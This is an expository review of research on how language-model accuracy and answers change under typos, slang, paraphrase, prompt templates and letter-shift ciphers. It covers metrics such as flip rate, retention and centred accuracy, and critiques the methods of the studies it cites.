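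Judges sometimes make strange mistakes. Tran's judge, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". On average, it accepted 15% of the edits that deliberately changed the content, compared with 67% of those meant to preserve meaning. The judge can clearly tell the two groups apart, but a single verdict is not very reliable. People aren't a perfect standard either, since Chataigner's annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on whether synonym paraphrases were valid.

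### Running pairs and repeating them

Researchers should test the model on both the original and altered versions of each question and compare the results question by question. If the clean and altered sets contained different questions, one set might be harder, which could account for a difference in scores.

Repeating the runs and averaging the results removes another source of noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and repetition help, using a benchmark of 164 programming tasks and models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, and with one run per task, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over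 repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same statistics apply when comparing one model's results on two versions of a question.

Repeating the same question also shows how often a model's answers change when the wording doesn't. Suppose a model changes 12% of its answers after a paraphrase. If it changes 10% when it sees the identical question twice, the paraphrase explains very little. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordering the options of multiple-choice questions with asking the same questions again. Reordering changed detectably more answers for only one model, gpt-6-luna. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so their estimate of the variation due to wording may include some chance variation, and they treat it as an upper limit.

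### Measuring the change

Take an invented test with 100 questions, each in an original and a paraphrased version:

| | Right on the paraphrase | Wrong on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the original** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong on the original** | 10 | 10 (4 with a new wrong answer) |

The *paired accuracy gap* is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the paraphrases. Here both are 80%, so the gap is zero. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the answer changes. Ten answers went from right to wrong, ten from wrong to right and four from one wrong answer to another, so the flip rate is 24%.

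*TIVS* (2026), a study of altered image inputs, gives the identity behind this. The gap depends only on the difference between the number of answers that get worse and the number that get better:

accuracy gap = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / number of questions

The flip rate adds the gains and losses instead of subtracting one from the other, and it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. The gap can therefore be zero however many answers flip, if the gains and losses balance.

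Tran replaced words in exam questions with words that people commonly confuse with them. Each model changed around fifty answers, but accuracy hardly moved for any of them. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.

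The definition of "flip" varies. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changed names and number formats in 677 maths problems, counts a flip only when an answer goes from right to wrong. By that definition, the invented model has a flip rate of 10%. This rate will be above zero for any model whose answers vary by chance, even if the altered questions are no harder.

Significance tests can mislead in a similar way. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave 24 older models simple logic questions about shapes. In some versions, invented words such as "marmal" replaced "triangle". They compared the versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed and checks for a significant difference between the numbers that changed in each direction. They found few significant differences and concluded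 that the models' behaviour was mostly stable. However, most of the models scored about as well as they would have by always giving the same answer. A model that guessed at random between two answers would change its result on about half the questions, equally in both directions, and the test would usually show no significant difference. The test can detect a consistent loss or gain, but it can't show that the answers stayed the same.

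When a question has more than two versions, researchers often report *consistency*, the share of questions on which the answer, or its correctness, is the same in every version. This measure gets stricter as the number of versions grows. If each of eleven rewordings had an independent 3% chance of changing the result, only about 72% of questions would be consistent across the original and all eleven rewordings. This makes it hard to compare consistency scores from tests with different numbers of versions.

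A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores high on consistency, but it isn't robust to surface form as defined here. People aren't perfectly consistent, at least in their opinions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about values roughly 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time.

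Romanou and colleagues use a different measure, which they call brittleness. They record whether the model answers each version of each question correctly, then split the variance in these results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model getting the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Brittleness is the second part's share of the total variance. It was about half for most of the open models they tested.

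Brittleness, the share of variance that comes from wording, means little without the model's accuracy, because it can be high even for a good model. If a model answers every question correctly in 95% of its versions, no question is harder than any other, so all the variance comes from the wording and brittleness is 100%. A model that always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong has a brittleness of zero, but its accuracy is only 50%.

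### Retention, chance and answer bias

To compare tests with different numbers of options, it helps to subtract what guessing would achieve. *Retention* does this:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on the original questions, s_pert is the score on the altered ones, and c is the score expected by chance, such as 33.3% with three equally common answers. R is 100 if the model scores equally well on both sets and 0 if it falls to chance on the altered one. Because R uses only average scores, it misses changes from right to wrong that are offset by changes from wrong to right, and it would be 100 in the invented test above. R is also unstable for weak models. A model that scores 40% on four-option questions is only 15 points above chance, so an error of 3 points in the altered score moves R by 20 points.

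Retention can also be misleading because a model may favour one answer when the text is damaged. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tested GPT-4o on natural language inference after deleting all the nouns, a much harsher change than a typo. Its accuracy was 81.5% on the clean text and fell by 28.2 points. By this measure, it retained about 41% of its above-chance performance. But its most frequent answer, out of three options, covered 38% of the clean items and 65% of the damaged ones.

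A model with *answer bias*, such as a strong lean towards "neutral", gets many items wrong even if it can still partly tell them apart. *Centred accuracy* corrects for this bias. For each item, the model gives every possible answer a score, usually the logarithm of its probability. The researcher subtracts each answer's average score across all items, then picks the answer with the highest remaining score for each item.

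Suppose that, on the damaged text, "neutral" has an average score of −0.3, "entailment" −2.0 and "contradiction" −2.5. On one item, the scores are −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0, so the raw choice is "neutral". Subtracting each label's average gives −0.2, +0.8 and −0.5, which changes the choice to "entailment", the label whose score is furthest above its average. The method doesn't use the correct answers.

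With this correction, GPT-4o's drop shrank from 28.2 to 20.9 points. If we apply the smaller drop to the same clean score, retention is about 57%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give 56%, probably because centring changes the clean score a little as well. The correction made an even bigger difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a fairly small one for OLMo 3 32B:

| Model | Share of items given the most frequent answer, clean → without nouns | Retention, raw | Retention, centred |
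|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% → 65% | 41% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 87% | 22% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 38% → 44% | 65% | 70% |

GPT-4o retains almost twice as much raw accuracy as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the two are fairly close after centring. A comparison of models can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers check for answer bias.

Raw accuracy better describes the service, because a user who sends a damaged question gets the biased answer. Centred accuracy is the better estimate of how much the model can still extract from the text, which matters more for claims about comprehension. It assumes that the bias is roughly the same for every item and that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the options. If 80% of the correct answers were "neutral", subtracting the average would remove a preference the model was right to have. The method also requires access to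 the answer scores, which not every company provides.

### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

A scorer can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. If the expected answer is "B" and the model writes "The second option, cygnet", a program that looks for a single letter may miss it. If rewording a question leads the model to answer in a different format, its measured accuracy can fall even though its answers are still correct.

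In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve *templates*, the fixed wording around a question that gives the instructions and lays out the options. They scored the answers with conventional methods, which compared the probabilities of the answer options or extracted an answer from the text by fixed rules. They also scored them with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response and used to check whether the response matched the correct answer.

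On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Gemma-2's conventional accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The problem was rigid scoring, but scoring by fixed rules isn't always rigid. The conventional scorer for the MATH benchmark could recognise equivalent expressions, such as two ways of writing the same fraction, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

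*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related weakness in scoring answers by their probability. Rewording only the correct option raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8% for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 14% for two larger ones. Such scores therefore partly measure how much probability the model assigns to the official wording of the answer. The gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers used whichever paraphrase of the correct answer scored highest and left the wrong options unchanged.

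Rigid scoring should explain less of the drop in scores after typos and paraphrases than after template changes. Hua and colleagues varied only the templates, the part of the prompt that specifies how to answer. Changing "A" to "(1)" gives the model a direct reason to answer in another format, whereas a typo or paraphrase inside the question leaves those instructions unchanged. Rigid scoring may still explain some of the drop. The base models that replied to oddly split text with "gauests" would have failed an exact match even if they had identified the right word. Tran's finding that answers flipped after typos and doubled spaces doesn't rule out a scoring effect either, because that experiment compared the probabilities of fixed options, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. The easiest check is to score the same responses again with a judge model or by hand and see how much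 of the drop remains.

Hua and colleagues' own data show that some instability remains when answers are marked fairly. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Over the whole sample, 73% of questions had the same result every time, right or wrong. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%, so about one question in seven changed its result at least once, even though average accuracy varied by only half a point. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Gemma-2 is a small model and was probably guessing on many of those, and a change of wording can easily alter a guess even if it wouldn't affect a model that knew the answer.

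## Measuring the loss from typos, slang and paraphrase

### Typos

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo, their keyboard-based typo generator, to test 18 open models from three families (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2) in 12 languages. The models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Half are base models, and the other half are the same models after instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions. The researchers added typos to the test items at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, but left the instructions unchanged. At 10%, the seven-word swan question gets one typo. Each prompt included three solved examples.

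At that rate, the Qwen models' average on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, fell from just over 50% to about 45%, while their average on natural language inference hardly changed. On grade-school maths problems, they scored about 40% with clean text and about 27% at the 70% rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

This conclusion looks weaker once we subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. A guess is right a third of the time in natural language inference and almost never in an open-answer maths problem. The table uses their figures for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B in four languages. The last column gives the result of the retention formula for the increase from 10% to 70% typos.

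| Test | Chance | Score at 10% typos | Score at 70% typos | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0% | 53.8% | 38.8% | 72% |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 76.6% | 61.9% | 71% |
| Natural language inference | 33% | 55.8% | 43.2% | 44% |
| Exam questions | 25% | 43.4% | 31.3% | 34% |

By this measure, the model's performance fell more on inference than on maths. MulTypo also doesn't alter numbers, so every maths problem kept some of its most important information. It is hard to tell from these results which kind of task typos affect most.

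The losses also varied by language. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models lost 10.6% of their clean score in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, while their English score rose slightly. Pattern coverage and understanding both predict something like this. The training text presumably contains far more misspelled English than misspelled Bengali, and a model that understands Bengali less well gets less help from the rest of the sentence when a word is damaged. Neither account explains why Gemma lost more in Russian, which is common on the web, than in Bengali, or why it lost nothing in Greek. However, the language averages come from partly different sets of tests, so small differences between them mean little.

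Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't make scores more stable. At the 40% rate, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on the maths problems, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as base models. Adding more solved examples to the prompt didn't reduce the loss either.

Typos can lower a model's accuracy even when they aren't disguising a question it has memorised. Zhao and colleagues also tested three Qwen3 models on 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, which are less likely to be in the training data. Accuracy still fell for nearly every model and language as typos increased, though 60 problems are too few to measure the size of the effect well.

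Romanou and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading commercial models of 2025. They grouped typos with other word-level damage, such as split words, merged words and extra spaces. For each model and benchmark, they took the loss from whichever kind of damage lowered the score most, then averaged those losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks. They did the same for three kinds of paraphrase.

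| Model | Points lost, worst word-level change | Points lost, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so they overstate what an ordinary typo does. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-5 ran with almost no internal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues regard its results as a lower bound on what it can do. Even so, the leading models were affected, and Opus 4.5 lost only one point less than an open model with 32 billion parameters.

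### Slang, casual style and dialect

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, compared spelling errors with two larger changes, a rewrite in very casual English and a rewrite in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, about 100 for each kind of change and each task, and people checked them. The score is the share of questions whose result changed in either direction. Averaged over five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1), the figures are:

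| Task | Spelling | Casual style | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | 5.8% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 4.5% | 14.6% | 13.7% |

Casual style and Singlish changed more results than spelling errors did, which isn't surprising because a spelling error alters a letter or two, while a change of style rewrites the sentence. Rewriting can also shift the meaning. In one *FLUKE* example, "He would not say no" becomes "He dun wan say no", which is closer to "He doesn't want to say no". To guard against this in the pronoun task, annotators chose the right answer to each altered item without seeing the original, and Otmakhova and colleagues discarded the items the annotators were unsure about.

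The figures for individual models are less reliable. On the pronoun task, Singlish wording changed 24.5% of GPT-4o's results but only 2.9% of GPT-5's, while casual wording changed 14% of GPT-5's. With about 100 questions, each changed result moves the score by about a point, and some answers may have changed by chance.

GPT-5 did no better when the prompt described how the text had been altered. If it had failed only because it didn't detect the unusual style, this description should have helped.

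New slang is a different test from Singlish or ordinary casual English, which have long been written down, because the new words may be more recent than the model's training text. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell severely on NEO-BENCH, a 2024 test of newly coined words. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) warns that models can misunderstand unusual slang and rare dialect phrases, but gives no measurement. If models rely on pattern coverage, they should fail on new words, but a person who has never heard a word may not understand it either. Such a failure therefore counts against understanding only if the sentence makes the new word's meaning clear.

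*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models associate African American English with racial stereotypes. A model could understand a question in that dialect perfectly and still treat its writer differently. A test that scores only right and wrong answers might miss this.

### Paraphrase

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 school science questions from ARC. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, so that neither would benefit from its own style. The answer options stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easy set and from 89% to 83% on the harder one. Mistral-7B's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%.

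Some of this loss probably comes from bad paraphrases. Navarro Carranza inspected the rewordings and found some that added or left out information. The automatic checks could not catch these because they tested only whether the new question was long enough and differed from the old one. When Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, even models of similar size, such as Llama 3.1 8B, lost a point or less on average. A stronger paraphraser may preserve the meaning better, or its wording may be easier for models to process. But GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on rewordings that barely affected the other models, so bad paraphrases can't be the main reason for its loss.

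Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on two kinds of paraphrase separately, replacing words with synonyms and changing sentence structure. They used Llama 3.3 70B to make the changes. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points with synonyms and 1.6 with changed sentence structure. They conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

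Their own example casts doubt on the larger figure. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes this option to "Ladder of necessities" and changes "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student who knew the material might hesitate too. Llama was instructed to keep specialist terms, but it replaced them here.

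For SQuAD, a test where the model has to find the answer in a passage, the researchers told Llama not to change the answer's wording. The gap between synonym and sentence-structure changes nearly disappeared, with average losses of 3.4 and 2.7 points respectively (on a score that gives partial credit). SQuAD and MMLU differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if damaged technical terms caused much of the loss on MMLU.

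Sentence structure is not always the less important of the two. When Otmakhova and colleagues turned active sentences into passive ones, an average of 2.6% of the five models' results changed on maths problems and 19.6% on the pronoun task. "Billy beat Tommy" and "Tommy was beaten by Billy" describe the same event but have different subjects, and a reader deciding who "he" is in the next clause may lean towards the subject. The choice of active or passive can therefore be evidence in the pronoun task even when it is irrelevant to a maths problem.

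### When a drop points to memorised wording

If a model has memorised a test question and its answer, rewording the question may hide the cue it depends on. Researchers therefore often treat a drop in accuracy after paraphrase as a sign of contamination. But a drop can also come from a bad paraphrase, an awkward sentence or ordinary sensitivity to wording. To isolate memorisation, researchers need to compare the drop on questions that were probably in the training data with the drop on questions that probably weren't.

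Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 78% on exposed questions when they are paraphrased, and from 80% to 76% on unexposed questions. The 4-point loss on unexposed questions estimates the effect of rewording on any question. The other 8 of the 12 points lost on exposed questions suggest that the model memorised their wording. This comparison works only if the two sets are about equally difficult and the paraphrases are equally good.

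Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to link models' exposure to MMLU questions with the effect of rewording them. They searched the web for 513 questions and counted 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that the search results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. They then gave six models 100 other questions in three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and an indirect version that described key things instead of naming them. In an indirect version of the swan question, "swan" might become "the large white bird in Tchaikovsky's most famous ballet". Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The largest drops, 19.8 points, were in law and ethics.

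Reddy and Karmakar argue that the subjects with the most contamination also had the largest drops. Their data don't support this well. When they chose the 100 questions to reword, they excluded those used in the web search, so they never measured exposure and rewording on the same question. To show that law was highly exposed, they cite the rate for accounting, another professional subject. Science and technology was the most exposed category and the humanities the least. Yet ethics, which they place in the humanities, had one of the two largest drops.

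The numbers have other problems. Each subject had only about 17 questions. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above chance, which looks more like an error in extracting its answers than a lack of knowledge. The average for the originals is 61.5% in the results by model and 66.0% in the results by subject, although both should summarise the same answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost about 13.5 points after paraphrase. Memorised wording could be the reason, but this experiment doesn't separate it from the other explanations.

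They also looked for memorisation more directly by hiding part of a question and asking the model to restore it. GPT-4o supplied the missing word in 62% of questions, but this is limited evidence of memorisation because the rest of a sentence often makes a missing word easy to guess. It also reproduced the exact text of a hidden wrong option 15.6% of the time. This is better evidence, although some wrong options can be predicted from the others, as "west" can be from "north", "south" and "east".

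A model that passes a paraphrase test may still have memorised the material, because paraphrasing can reveal memorised wording but is a poor test for memorised content. The model could have learned the answer to a question about Maslow without depending on the exact words, and a light rewording would then leave its score unchanged.

### Patients' messages and medical questions

Exam scoring counts every changed answer equally, but in medicine a changed answer can mean that a sick person stays at home. Gourabathina and colleagues altered patient messages in ways that shouldn't affect treatment, using 61 cases of cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They sampled each case at least three times and recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive further resources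 such as tests.

| Change to the message | Self-management advice | Advice to visit | Advice on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The figures are the percentage points that each change added to the rate at which the advice shifted. Some of these shifts were towards less care. On the self-management question, colourful language raised the rate of shifts towards less care by 6.5 points. Typos raised it by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Typos therefore made patients more likely to get different advice, but not clearly more likely to be told to stay at home.

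The result for colourful language needs more caution than the result for typos. Fixed rules produced the typos, while the small Llama 3 8B model wrote the colourful versions and made the messages about 10% to 15% longer. The rewriting may have added or obscured something relevant. A dramatic tone may also carry information, since a doctor might reasonably wonder whether a patient is exaggerating. All four models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

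*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports smaller effects for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 medical exam questions. For GPT-3.5, the "response rate" fell from 99.2% with the original wording to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with altered sentence structures. Alkaeed treats this as a loss of accuracy, but the formula counts "valid" responses without defining the term. The other main scores measure how similar an answer's text is to the reference answer, and Alkaeed acknowledges that they can miss a negation. The paper also treats "auscultation" and "stethoscope" as synonyms, although the first means listening to the body and the second is the instrument. These measurements don't establish the paper's warning that minor rewording can produce dangerous advice, though the warning may be right.

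### Do larger models lose less?

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more robust. When Tsuji and colleagues inserted a letter into the most important word of a definition, larger versions of Gemma 2 kept more of their accuracy. Altıntaş and colleagues found that robustness increased only slightly with size overall. The results for typos, casual style and synonyms look just as mixed. Each row lists models from one family in order of size.

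| Test | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 10% typos | Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B | 9.9%, 5.7%, 3.7% of the clean score |
| Zhao and colleagues, 10% typos | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 5.7%, 8.2%, 5.7% of the clean score |
| Romanou and colleagues, worst word-level change | Qwen: 4B, 8B, 32B | 9.3, 8.5, 7.5 points |
| Otmakhova and colleagues, spelling in maths | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 10%, 2%, 2% of results changed |
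| Otmakhova and colleagues, casual style in maths | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 16%, 6%, 6% of results changed |
| Kostić and colleagues, synonyms on MMLU | Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2.7, 5.7, 8.7, 9.5 points |

The last row differs from the others. Kostić and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.84) between a model's size and its loss on MMLU across all 23 models, and they conclude that larger models can be more fragile. However, a small model that mostly guesses has few points above chance to lose. Gemma 3 1B scored 38.8% on clean questions with four options, only 13.8 points above chance, so it couldn't have lost 20 points by misunderstanding the questions.

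Retention corrects for this. After the synonym changes, the four Gemma models kept 80%, 82%, 81% and 82% of their above-chance scores, in order of size. Qwen3 kept 76% at 4 billion parameters and 84% at both 30 and 235 billion. On this measure, larger models were about as steady as smaller ones or somewhat steadier. On Kostić and colleagues' other two tests, SQuAD and a set of open clinical questions, larger models lost less even before any correction.

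Most of the evidence suggests that size helps modestly, with the clearest gains among small models. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut the average share of changed maths results from 10.8% to 4.2%, but the share was 5.5% at 405 billion. Larger models both memorise more and perform better on tests of reasoning, so either could explain why they are steadier.

### Does robustness add anything to accuracy?

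Larger models also tend to be more accurate, and robustness may simply come with accuracy. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with nine open models and six datasets, ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to graduate-level science. Each model answered 100 questions from each dataset in 24 set-ups, which combined two prompt templates, two numbers of solved examples, two settings for output randomness, and three levels of noise, such as tabs in place of spaces. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

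Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in every set-up for 81% to 94% of the reviews. High accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this consistency, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would be right in all 24 set-ups for only about 48% of reviews. Instead, the models' mistakes were concentrated on a few difficult reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it, and that researchers may not need to study robustness so much on its own.

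The strong relationship comes largely from comparing very different datasets. Average accuracy was 97% on the film reviews and 45% on the graduate-level science. Models with similar accuracy can still differ a lot in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller one to 56%.

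A model can also be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which defines robustness by how much a model's score on a question varies. Llama 3.1 8B almost always failed on the financial questions, so its scores varied little. It was 4% accurate but had a robustness score of 63%, higher than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was 47% accurate.

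Their own experiment also provides little evidence about rewording. The paraphrases changed only the template around the questions, with one new version per dataset, and left the questions unchanged. A model that had memorised a question could therefore have recognised it in all 24 set-ups. This weakens their argument that contamination played only a small part because the original version rarely stood out.

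Other studies disagree about how much rewording affects comparisons between models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues found that the ranking on MMLU stayed almost the same after rewording, with a rank correlation of 0.98 or more. But their 23 models differed widely in ability, so a loss of a few points would seldom move one past another unless their scores were already close.

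A close link between accuracy and robustness is ambiguous evidence of understanding. A model that understands film reviews should be both accurate and robust, but so should one trained on a vast number of them, and the tasks that models have mastered are often the ones with the most examples online. When the two scores are closely linked, high robustness adds little evidence of understanding beyond what accuracy already provides.

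### How people respond to rewording

Survey researchers have known for decades that two wordings of a question with the same meaning can also produce different distributions of answers from people, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out. That study measured a similar effect in a language model labelling texts. Restructuring the clauses of the instructions shifted its labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

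Some of this instability comes from the texts rather than the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels under different prompts with people's labels. The models' answers generally varied more on texts that people disagreed about, although the strength and even the direction of this relationship differed between models. If a text is ambiguous, a slightly different prompt may reasonably lead to a different answer.

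These comparisons mostly concern opinions and judgements, which may have no single right answer, so they don't justify a model answering "cygnet" to one version of the swan question and "duckling" to another. The pronoun task in *FLUKE* comes closer to a fair comparison, because it included altered items only if people found a clear answer to them. A casual rewrite still changed the models' results on about one item in seven.

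*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared clinicians with language models on the same patient cases, which varied in gender, style and format. They decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see someone or needed further resources. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes in gender and style of language affected the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. The altered styles may sometimes have hidden or played down clinical details, but the clinicians read those versions too.

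## Using scrambled words and ciphers to separate a rule from familiar patterns

Unusual wordings tend to be both less familiar and harder to work out, so it is hard to tell why a model does worse on them. A letter-shift cipher can vary familiarity while keeping difficulty almost the same. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The same rule, moving every letter back by the size of the shift, decodes all 25 possible shifts.

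A reader can decode a word by hand by numbering the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, subtracting the shift from each letter's number, and adding 26 if the result is below 1. The word "swan" is encoded as "fjna" with a shift of 13 and as "eimz" with a shift of 12.

| Original letter | Shift 13 | Decoding | Shift 12 | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | f (6) | 6 − 13 + 26 = 19 | e (5) | 5 − 12 + 26 = 19 |
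| w | j (10) | 10 − 13 + 26 = 23 | i (9) | 9 − 12 + 26 = 23 |
| a | n (14) | 14 − 13 = 1 | m (13) | 13 − 12 = 1 |
| n | a (1) | 1 − 13 + 26 = 14 | z (26) | 26 − 12 = 14 |

Shifting each letter of "swan" forward 13 places in the alphabet gives "fjna", and shifting each letter 12 places gives "eimz". Anyone who can decode one can also decode the other. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *Embers of Autoregression* that a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. People use it on online forums to hide puzzle solutions and plot spoilers. A model that applies the rule should therefore do about equally well at both shifts, while one that relies on familiar examples should do much better at 13.

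Moving a letter forwards or backwards by 13 gives the same result, because 13 is half of 26. This gives a shift of 13 an advantage over a shift of 12, since a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer only with 13. Comparing the shifts 1, 2 and 3 avoids this problem.

### GPT-4 and the three common shifts

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary English sentences at each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and included one solved example. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of the sentences at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and less than 3% at every other shift. Its accuracy was 82% at a shift of 1, 2% at 2 and 76% at 3 (the shift Julius Caesar used). GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at any other shift.

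The result for a shift of 2 is very hard to explain if GPT-4 was applying the general rule. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain it either, since a shift of 2 makes words look no stranger than a shift of 3, and GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words in a separate test. The cipher version of the swan question uses a shift of 1, so GPT-4 could well have decoded it without being able to decode most other shifts.

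The failures were often fluent. At a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also did worse when the correct answer was itself unlikely text. At a shift of 13, its accuracy was 51% on ordinary sentences but 13% on sentences with unusual words in a jumbled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

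P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well the coded text fits a possible answer, and the second measures how likely that answer is as text. If a system applied the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every answer except the right one, so the second wouldn't matter. If the system can't determine exactly how the cipher works, several answers remain possible, and it will tend to choose the most ordinary sentence. The formula describes the problem the model has to solve, but the model doesn't necessarily calculate these terms.

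People also use expectations about language when they read bad handwriting, so a model's preference for likely text doesn't show a lack of understanding. But that preference does mean that success on ordinary sentences reflects knowledge of English as well as knowledge of the cipher.

### When the model writes out its steps

GPT-4 had to answer those questions directly. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked it to decode one letter at a time and write each letter down before giving the whole word. They used seven-letter strings that each consisted of exactly two tokens, ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Different ways of solving the problem should produce different results:

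| How the model works | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| It applies the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| It applies the rule with occasional errors | Lower when each letter has further to move |
| It relies on memorised examples | A peak at the common shift of 13 |
| It favours likely answers | Higher for common words than for nonsense |

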